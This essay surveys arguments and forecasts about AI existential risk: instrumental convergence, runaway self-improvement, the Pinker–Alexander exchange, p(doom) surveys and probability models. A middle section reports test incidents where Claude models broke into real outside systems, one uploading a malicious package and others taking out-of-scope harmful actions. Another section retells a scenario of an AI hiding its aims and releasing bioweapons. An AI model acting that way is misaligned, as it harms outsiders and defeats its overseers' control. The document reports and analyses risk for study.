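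In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026), who disclaims expertise, argues that the instrumental convergence thesis is too unclear to have made real predictions and that its best interpretation is a poor model of how AI behaves, but that forecasts of AI takeover nevertheless rely heavily on it. The essay opens with a remark by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that the dangers of AI are "not easily identified from the armchair". Gallow's own study found some of the proposed subgoals plausibly convergent and others not. The legal scholar Peter Salib doubts that AI would pursue one such subgoal, self-improvement, because it might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor.

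Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written on AI safety, argues that building advanced AI without goals is possible and desirable. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, expects that developers will build goal-pursuing systems anyway because they are useful for complex tasks, or that goals will emerge when developers train systems for those tasks. By 2026 the industry had developed largely as Carlsmith expected. Companies sell agents to carry out tasks, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to complete one.

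### Whether growth in intelligence would run away

The power-seeking argument depends on AI being able to win a contest with humanity. One reason to expect such AI is the singularity hypothesis, that progress will become very rapid once AI can contribute to AI research. David Chalmers argues that there will be human-level AI, soon afterwards AI that surpasses most humans, and soon after that AI far above any human. The last step depends on his "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If that is true, an AI slightly better than its designers could design one slightly better than itself, and so on.

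In Nick Bostrom's version, optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. Once AI supplies most of that effort, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one, so progress accelerates if recalcitrance stays low.

The philosopher David Thorstad rejects both versions. According to Bales and colleagues, he argues on empirical grounds that the rapid growth of recent decades should soon level off. He also thinks Chalmers gives too little reason to believe the proportionality thesis, and that Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance are either unconvincing or too weak to support an explosion.

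The total improvement depends heavily on proportionality, as some invented numbers illustrate. If each generation of AI designs a successor 10% better than itself, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times better than the original. If each gain is instead half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the improvements continue forever, but their total stays below 22%. Chalmers himself considers the possibility of diminishing returns.

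Bales and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether intelligence can be measured on a scale that allows multiplication. The proportionality thesis requires such a scale, because it says that C = a × I, where C is design capacity, I is intelligence and a is a positive constant. The Mohs scale, by contrast, only ranks minerals by which ones can scratch others, so a mineral ranked 8 is not twice as hard as one ranked 4. If intelligence can only be ranked in this way, the proportionality thesis is meaningless, and so is the 10% in the example above.

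They also give reasons not to dismiss the thesis. The gains could come indirectly, through years of trial and error, and proportionality needs to hold only until AI reaches superintelligence. The argument also doesn't need the word "intelligence", because it works for any ability that can be used to increase itself, such as skill at designing AI systems. They conclude that neither side has made a fully convincing case.

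The predictions that progress would level off have not done well so far. Those that Bales and colleagues cite date from 2012 to 2022, and progress had not levelled off by late 2026. Thorstad's criticisms of the theory are stronger, but they mainly concern how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would still be dangerous if it took thirty years of ordinary engineering to build, though people would have longer to notice the problem and address it.

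### Models that entered real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

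Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned because the models had evidence that the systems were real, but discounted it and carried on recklessly. Without that evidence, their mistake would have been innocent. In a statement from 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), the company faults the models for motivated reasoning and for being willing to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It also admits a failure of operational security, which was the humans' fault.

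The assessment found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed one of them, so the company widened the search to about 481 million. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is some reassurance about the past, although Claude was reviewing the conduct of Claude models. Four in 481 million is not a misbehaviour rate, because the great majority of those transcripts showed no sign that the model could reach a real system.

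A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute gives a better idea of how often a model misbehaves when it has the chance. The institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, about a fifth, and these actions affected real people and organisations. The figure comes from one model in one hacking exercise with its cyber safeguards off, so it can't be applied to ordinary use. But the internet access was deliberate, so a misconfiguration doesn't explain the result. The institute has also reported that recent models are becoming harder to oversee.

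These incidents support the early steps of the theoretical argument, because the models harmed outsiders as a means of reaching a narrow goal that the testers had set. But recklessness and motivated reasoning are not the same as a drive to gather resources or avoid shutdown. Arepo likewise criticises the use of instrumental convergence to explain the Hugging Face attack.

### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence and motives

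The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued for years that fears of an AI apocalypse rest on a confused idea of intelligence. On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that such debates are a spectator sport. He called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous" and gave his reasons in writing instead. Alexander answered on 6 October, and Pinker replied at much greater length in November.

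Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals, through dull and clever humans, to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander replies that his argument requires nothing so grand. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass humans. He also reviews Pinker's past doubts about AI. In 2022 the AI critic Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures, but GPT-4 answered correctly. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that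 AI could not infer that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that it would improve exponentially.

Alexander adds evidence that mental abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. The AI models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in these skills.

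Alexander has the stronger argument about whether AI will keep improving. But abilities can rise together and still be at very different levels. A model could be far better than any human at proofs and worse than a teenager at judging whether a stranger is lying, even if each new version improves at both. The danger depends on how good a system is at the specific tasks needed to gain power. Alexander's ranking of models also doesn't establish runaway growth, which requires the stronger proportionality thesis.

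Pinker's point about observation and experiment also has some merit. Even a very clever machine can't deduce exactly how an untested pathogen would spread. Somebody would have to do the laboratory work, which takes time and equipment and might attract attention. This makes a takeover slower and riskier for the AI, but not impossible, since people learn about the world in the same slow way and have still built terrible weapons.

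The dispute about motives is older. The introduction to Pinker's essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him complaining that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argues that the drives of despots and serial killers come from natural selection in one species of primate. In a passage in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker calls it a fallacy that intelligence implies a will to power, because the two traits merely happened to come together in humans. He says that a system that turned people into paperclips because making paperclips was its only goal would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent it and give it power.

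Pinker is right that intelligence alone doesn't bring ambition, and the power-seeking argument doesn't assume that it does. The theorem prover would acquire money and electricity only because they help it prove theorems. Similarly, Claude didn't need a desire for power to break into a stranger's computer. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review of the exchange, reports Alexander's view that a machine can have goals beyond those its builders intended. The boat and the shields are small examples of this.

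A system also wouldn't have to be stupid to pursue goals its developers didn't intend. It might fully understand what they wanted and still pursue whatever its training instilled. People know that natural selection gave them a sex drive because it led to children, and they use contraception anyway.

Pinker's more promising argument is that AI depends on people. According to Robbins, Pinker sees the machines' need for human-made chips and electricity as a safeguard against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of these supplies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs a similar argument by Blake Richards and his co-writers. On this argument, until the whole economy is automated, a superintelligence would need humans roughly as humans need oxygen-producing plants, and people could stop at any of several milestones along the way.

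"The Argument from Human Survival to Urgent Action on AI" casts doubt on checks that come after superintelligence exists, because a system much better than people at persuasion, trading and impersonation could probably get what it needed without their informed consent. It presents earlier checks as more promising, and quotes Pinker's own advice for dealing with a malevolent, all-powerful computer: "don't build one." Miotti wants governments to make that advice law.

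The two men disagree less about policy than the tone of their letters suggests. According to Robbins, both think AI is dangerous and should be regulated.

### The danger from people

Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but think the danger comes from the people who build and use it. The clearest case is misuse, which doesn't require superintelligence or an AI with goals of its own. *Examining Popular Arguments* describes how researchers showed that an AI system designed to find medicines could easily be used to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than any known. The same approach might produce worse pathogens, and language models could give far more people the expertise to make them.

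The human-frailty argument generalises from such cases. Designers fail to foresee what their systems will do, users trust them too much or abuse them, and regulators are short-sighted or partisan. On this view, correcting these failings would make separate work on AI takeover largely unnecessary.

Torben Swoboda and six co-authors assess this argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and doubt that human frailty lies behind every such risk. Researchers working independently might each behave sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender can answer that combining results carelessly is itself a frailty. But if every disaster counts as human frailty when traced back far enough, the claim is trivially true and gives no guidance about what to fix. Finding out which failings matter most may well require studying the takeover scenarios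 that, according to the argument, we should neglect.

Swoboda and co-authors also doubt that people can overcome their failings well enough. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the most eminent AI researchers, disagree so much about the risk that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong. If superintelligence threatens humanity, people will probably get only one chance to respond correctly, so a programme that makes developers a little wiser after each accident would be too slow.

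The 2026 incidents involved both human and machine failings. A correct configuration would have kept Claude off the internet in the first four cases Anthropic examined, but the British test involved no configuration mistake. Better human procedures are worth having because they can contain a reckless model, but they don't make it less reckless.

### From misbehaviour to extinction

Evidence that models misbehave does not show that they could kill everyone. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a research review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, treats as established that AI is improving rapidly at mathematics, programming and autonomous work, and that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. But it judges that current systems lack the abilities they would need to escape human control permanently. According to the report, experts disagree about how likely later systems are to do so.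 The report came out in February, before Anthropic and the UK institute disclosed their incidents, so its judgement of current systems applies to earlier models.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 with Alexander as a co-author, describes one way a misaligned system could cause human extinction. Pinker (2026) quotes its darker ending in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* In that ending, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe that they have solved alignment. It provides cures for most diseases, ends poverty, and covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In 2030, finding people an impediment, it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

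The factories and solar panels matter to the dispute with Pinker because an AI with its own industry no longer depends on people for chips and electricity. The story also requires an AI that conceals its aims until it is ready, weapons that work as planned, and governments that notice too late. The models in Anthropic's four cases did not try to hide what they were doing. A coherent story is weak evidence, and each extra condition makes it less probable, although no experiment has shown that any of this is impossible.

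Nobody can directly test whether an AI could exterminate people, since that would mean letting it try. Researchers can test for some of the capabilities it would need, such as deceiving a monitor or helping to design a pathogen. Success in these tests makes extermination more plausible, but doesn't show that one system could combine the capabilities against armies and health services that were fighting back. If a 2026 model can't design a pathogen, that is also little evidence that a superintelligence couldn't.

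Permanent loss of control would also make the danger premise true, and it requires much less than the story in *AI 2027*. The evidence that agents act recklessly and that developers can't see their systems' goals bears more directly on loss of control than on extinction, so a critic who finds the extinction story absurd may still have to accept the premise.

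## Estimates of the probability of extinction

The probability premise is about how likely AI is to end humanity, so showing that it could do so is not enough to support the premise. People who argue about AI risk usually state their estimates as p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. This number expresses a degree of belief, which a person can hold with or without data. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% thinks such a catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten.

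### One name for many questions

Two people who both say 10% may be estimating different things. Amodei's estimate, for instance, allows for survivors, while Irving's does not. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) lists Amodei's and Yudkowsky's figures in the same table as Elon Musk's 10–30%, as though all three had answered the same question. Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% covers a decade, but Shendruk gives the period as "by 2030". A 10% risk that built up evenly over ten years would reach only about 4% by the end of 2030.

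A headline can describe a different event from the one a speaker warned about. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026) reported this under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, but Christiano's sentence does not mention extinction.

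Some estimates are also conditional. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) says that Christiano once estimated a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. A reader who accepts that figure but thinks human-level AI has only a 60% chance of arriving this century would put the chance of doom by this route at about 30%.

A p(doom) estimate depends on what humanity does about the risk, and people leave out this condition more often than any other. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of doom is 2% with a strict treaty and 20% without one, and is 90% sure that governments will sign the treaty. Her p(doom) is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%. If governments saw this low figure and decided not to sign, her estimate would rise to 20%. A low p(doom) is therefore not an argument against acting when it reflects confidence that people will act.

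### What AI researchers answered

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results of the largest survey of AI researchers, held in October 2023. The 2,778 participants had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Each participant received one of the survey's three questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, chosen at random.

| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
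|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no date | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no date | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median estimate was 5% for extinction from AI advances and 10% for extinction from losing control of AI. These medians are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of those ways together. No individual researcher contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version of the question. The share answering at least 10% was 47% for the first version and 51% for the second. Because many people choose round numbers, this small difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. It would be a mistake to base a policy on the difference between the medians.

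Nearly all the participants also divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, on the assumption that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. If nine researchers say 1% and the tenth says 90%, the median is 1% but the mean is 9.9%. The mean is the better summary for someone who thinks each of the ten is equally likely to be right, and the median is better for someone who thinks the tenth is confused.

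*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the same 5% median for the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, although AI changed greatly over that period. The judgement may be stable, or 5% may be what people write when they mean "unlikely, but not negligible". Many participants combined such estimates with optimism. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. More than half of those asked also thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, either to a large extent or almost entirely.

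According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines about the 2023 survey all reported some version of a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. They left out disempowerment, which may account for much of the 5%. Other critics argued that worried researchers were more likely to take part. Katja Grace, who led the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods. The organisers compared groups of researchers and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This makes bias by, say, seniority or country less likely, but worried researchers within any such group could still have been more likely to respond.

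The next survey, from 2024, became public only in September 2026. Grace and her colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences. Most were academics without company ties. Alexander reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and expects current numbers would be higher.

Both surveys are partly out of date because they predate an OpenAI model's solution of one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The solution came within about three years of the 2023 survey, whose participants didn't expect AI to have an even chance of solving one within ten years. Their views on policy may have changed too. In 2023, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new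 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions and samples differ, so this is only a rough sign of a trend.

### Experts against superforecasters

Researchers who build AI may be poor forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and tried to persuade one another. The participants included 88 superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars, along with 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological threats, and 15 people who study existential risk in general.

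The median estimate of the probability of extinction was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts, 2% among specialists in nuclear and biological risk, and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. The 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median runs from 0.49% to 10%. Individuals within each group disagreed even more. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

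Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organisers' summary, says that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite payments for persuading others. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. Those who were worried put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Much of the disagreement came from broader differences in worldview, such as how readily the world changes.

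The superforecasters have a better record than the AI experts, but it comes from questions that were resolved within months or a few years. The AI experts know more about the technology, though some of them chose the field because they expected it to transform the world. The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of the probability of catastrophe, but that skill may not extend to predicting extinction. The tournament took place before the release of GPT-4, so its figures are weak evidence of how either group would judge the AI agents of 2026.

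Newer forecasts mostly concern mass death, which is easier to define than doom. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts of a global catastrophe, linked to AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert gives this a probability of 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid, the probability by 2030 is 1%.

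A newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, has AI systems make the forecasts. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that these systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Hubinger puts the chance of a much worse event within a decade at over 10%, so at least one of these forecasts is badly wrong. Neither set of mass-death figures includes the risk of a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies, so they can't replace estimates of existential risk.

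### Carlsmith's six steps

Asking people for one number doesn't reveal how they reached it. In the 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith instead divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power: 65%.
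2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but look attractive enough to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
5. Their pursuit of power grows until they have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity: 40%.
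6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5.1%. Carlsmith called the estimate subjective and highly unstable, and in May 2022 raised it to over 10%.

If events since 2021 have made the first two steps in the list certain, both percentages become 100% and the result rises to 9.9%. Complete confidence that capable AI agents will exist and that companies will want to use them therefore only doubles the estimated risk. The remaining uncertainty is about whether training gives AI the wrong goals and whether people can contain the consequences, and AI's successes in mathematics aren't evidence about either.

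Multiplying many steps can also mislead. If someone gives each of six steps a probability of 80%, the product is 26%. If they split each step in two and give every new step 80%, the product falls to 7%, though nothing about the world has changed. People tend to forget that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. If AI agents had already done a trillion dollars of damage and no one had managed to stop them, a further loss of control would be much more likely than it looks today. Carlsmith's calculation covers only AI that seeks power for itself. Engineered pandemics made by people with AI's help would add to the total.

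### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues approach the problem from the other end and list four ways in which humanity could survive:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** some AI does have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable it.

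The paper compares the four layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, so disaster happens only if all four fail. If each layer has a 50% chance of holding, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The paper also repeats the calculation with other probabilities.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
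| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Hopeful about alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Hopeful about a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The optimist gives each layer nine times the pessimist's chance of holding and ends up with a chance of doom more than 6,000 times lower. The inputs are too uncertain for the calculation to give a precise answer, so it is more useful for testing whether someone's views are consistent. Cappelen and colleagues point out that a person who puts the combined chance of the two plateaus at 80% still accepts a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will appear. To keep doom below 5%, that person must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will then work.

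The four layers may not be independent. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be easy or hard for people to keep in check, and that each layer has an 80% chance of holding in the easy case and 20% in the hard case. Each layer still has a 50% chance of holding overall, but the chance that all four fail rises to ½ × 0.2⁴ + ½ × 0.8⁴, or about 20.6%, more than three times the earlier figure. If the first layer fails, the hard case becomes more likely, and the second layer's chance of holding falls from 50% to 32%. A commercial race could make the failures correlated in this way, since hurried companies would lobby against a ban, skimp on alignment and cut back on oversight.

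A failure in one layer can also make another stronger. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that a serious accident caused by a failure of oversight could lead humanity to ban further research. Their method allows for both effects, because each percentage is supposed to be the chance that a layer holds given that the earlier ones have failed. Answering 50% four times is therefore a substantial claim, since it implies that three failures in a row would give no reason to worry more about the fourth layer.

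They also count survival over a few thousand years, so oversight would have to be extremely reliable. If a system for catching dangerous AI had a 0.1% chance of failing in any given year, it would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. A p(doom) over such a period is a poor guide to the risk over the next decade. They admit that there may be other ways to survive. A fifth layer with a 50% chance of working would halve the moderate optimist's figure to about 3.1%.

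### The case against the numbers

The multiplication in both calculations is correct, but the inputs are guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't rely on such guesses. They don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise or as a help to private companies. But a government that restricts, for example, the open release of AI models burdens people who may reasonably doubt the danger, and it owes them an explanation that a forecaster's intuition doesn't provide.

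Forecasters have no reference class for human extinction from AI, meaning a set of similar cases from which to estimate its probability. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these indicates whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

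A tested theory can sometimes support a probability estimate when there are no past cases. No recorded asteroid impact has wiped out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. They can use that relationship to estimate how often asteroids large enough to cause a global catastrophe hit Earth. No comparable model exists for AI, because the unknowns concern technology and politics rather than a physical system.

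The remaining reason to trust an estimate is the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record of practical length could show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event. The first always reports it, but the second reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The second would therefore call a one-in-a-million danger a one-in-a-hundred danger, a ten-thousandfold error. Yet their forecasts differ only for events with a probability below 1%, and then by less than one percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored higher.

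That number is so large partly because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, which increases the role of luck. If they answered the same questions, the number would be roughly a hundred thousand. No person could research that many questions in a career, but an AI forecaster could. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook already covers smaller disasters, such as a thousand deaths, and people will be able to check some of those forecasts. A good record on them would still leave the problem of the reference class, because a system might predict industrial accidents well without being able to predict anything about superintelligence.

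Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often enter AI research because they think it can change the world, and those already worried about extinction may be drawn to forecasting it. Some scoring rules also impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to round up. These biases are plausible, but others work in the opposite direction. For example, it is uncomfortable for a researcher to believe that her own profession may kill her children.

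Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". On this view, an expert's estimate is supported only by the expert's reputation, and combining many baseless estimates produces another. The claim about combining estimates is right if everyone shares the same errors, because averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person. Shendruk adds that religions have been predicting the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. But people can check past predictions of extinction only if humanity has survived, so they would find that every prediction had failed, however dangerous the past had been.

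Pinker notes that Alexander's range for the probability of human extinction by AI, one in five to one in three, makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The comparison makes the range sound absurd. But the odds on Rubio come from a betting market, where people who are wrong lose money, and extinction forecasts have no such market. In the earlier letter to Alexander, Pinker says that bets should be about verifiable predictions, and nobody could collect on a bet that everyone will die. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, an interview with Pinker, Shermer (2026) takes up the question of where such precise-sounding estimates come from. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figures have helped make p(doom) famous, concedes much of this. Harford quotes him as calling 10% "not unreasonable" and adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

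### Why people still give numbers

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who refuse to give probabilities still make vaguer forecasts. When an intelligence analyst asked 23 NATO officers what phrases such as "highly likely" meant, their answers varied widely. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would increase the risk, and Hickman asks by how much.

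Hickman also denies that forecasting requires a clear reference class. In December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. By 11 February it was 70%, when some newspapers were still explaining why Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that a group can combine confusing evidence better than a commentator. However, wars have happened many times before, and this question was settled within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in geopolitics.

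Hickman's better argument is that numbers show what would change someone's mind. In an invented example, a sceptic puts the probability of extinction from AI at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. Both would be more concerned if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who gives such an attack a 1% chance, would raise their estimate to one in a thousand, while the worried person, who gives it an 80% chance, would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

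Hickman does not mention that the sceptic's estimates are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the attack causes extinction together give a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction. The sceptic's overall estimate should be at least that high, but it is ten times lower. Nobody would notice the mistake if the sceptic had said only that the risk was "negligible" and that an attack would be "concerning". Using probabilities to check whether a person's beliefs are consistent requires no reference class, because it does not test whether the beliefs are true.

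Another reply is that if estimates of the chance of extinction are unreliable, an estimate of zero is unreliable too, so doubting them doesn't justify planning as if there were no risk. In the survival-stories calculation, even giving every layer a 90% chance of success leaves a one in ten thousand risk of extinction, and it is hard to see what would justify that much confidence in a permanent ban or in perfect oversight.

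Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that governments rightly ignore many dangers they can't rule out, such as an alien invasion. But there is more evidence for the danger from AI. Companies are spending heavily to build more capable systems, and some current systems have broken into real computers while pursuing narrow goals. This evidence makes the danger more credible than an arbitrary fantasy, and a government can explain it to the public, although it isn't enough to calculate a probability.

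### How much certainty the argument needs

The survival argument does not need a point estimate of the probability of extinction. A person who would support a licensing law if that probability were 7% would almost certainly support it at 6%, and none of the texts by Yudkowsky and Soares, Miotti, Irving, and Amodei depends on an exact figure.

The argument needs more than the claim that nobody can rule out extinction from AI. Nobody can rule out extinction from a ban on AI either, since humanity might then lack the AI it needed to cure a future pandemic. If a bare possibility were enough to require action, it would require both banning AI and not banning it. Defenders of the argument therefore have to claim that one danger is more probable than the other, even if they don't put a number on either.

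The argument requires a range of estimates whose lower end is high enough to justify the proposed action. In the tournament, the middle half of the AI experts gave answers between 0.25% and 12%. That whole range is high enough for someone who would accept a cheap safety rule at a risk of 0.1%, but someone who would accept an international halt only above 5% can't decide from it and needs better evidence or a different argument. How low a probability can be and still create a duty is a moral question, so surveying AI researchers can't settle it.

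Even an accurate p(doom) might not help much with choosing a policy. Harford describes a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about what form it would take. They could have forecast demand exactly and still not foreseen laptops and game consoles. A government that knew the risk was 8% would not know whether the danger came from stolen models, reckless agents or a gradual loss of influence, each of which calls for different measures.

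The Forecasting Research Institute's comparison of slow and rapid progress comes closest to showing how much a policy would lower the risk, but it doesn't measure the effect of a deliberate slowdown. Progress might be slow because the science is hard, in which case AI would be weaker in 2030 and rivals would have nothing to gain by racing ahead. But if a law slowed progress in one country, its rivals could still race ahead.

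## How bad human extinction would be

Almost everyone agrees that it would be terrible if AI killed everyone. They disagree about why, and their reasons affect how much they should be willing to give up to avoid a small chance of it. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asks which of the two differences is greater.

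Parfit expects most people to say that the difference between peace and the smaller war is greater. That answer makes sense if only the number of deaths counts. In a world of eight billion people, the smaller war would kill about 7.9 billion, and the larger one would add only 80 million. Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is far greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and people could go on living on Earth for a billion years or more, so nearly all of human history may still be to come. Survivors of the smaller war might rebuild and have that history.

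Two very different groups could agree with Parfit. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of the happiness that future people would have had. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness but care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, and they expect the greatest achievements in these to come in later centuries.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about public opinion on 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Most did not think extinction was uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left enough survivors for recovery. But Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50% when participants were asked to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were also asked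 to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Many people may not have been thinking about the distant future when they first answered. The prompts may also have pushed them towards one answer, and a survey can't show which answer is right.

### Three views of extinction by AI

The philosopher Émile Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as one might separate dying from being dead. Nearly everyone accepts that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or cut lives short. Torres distinguishes three positions by what they imply about the state.

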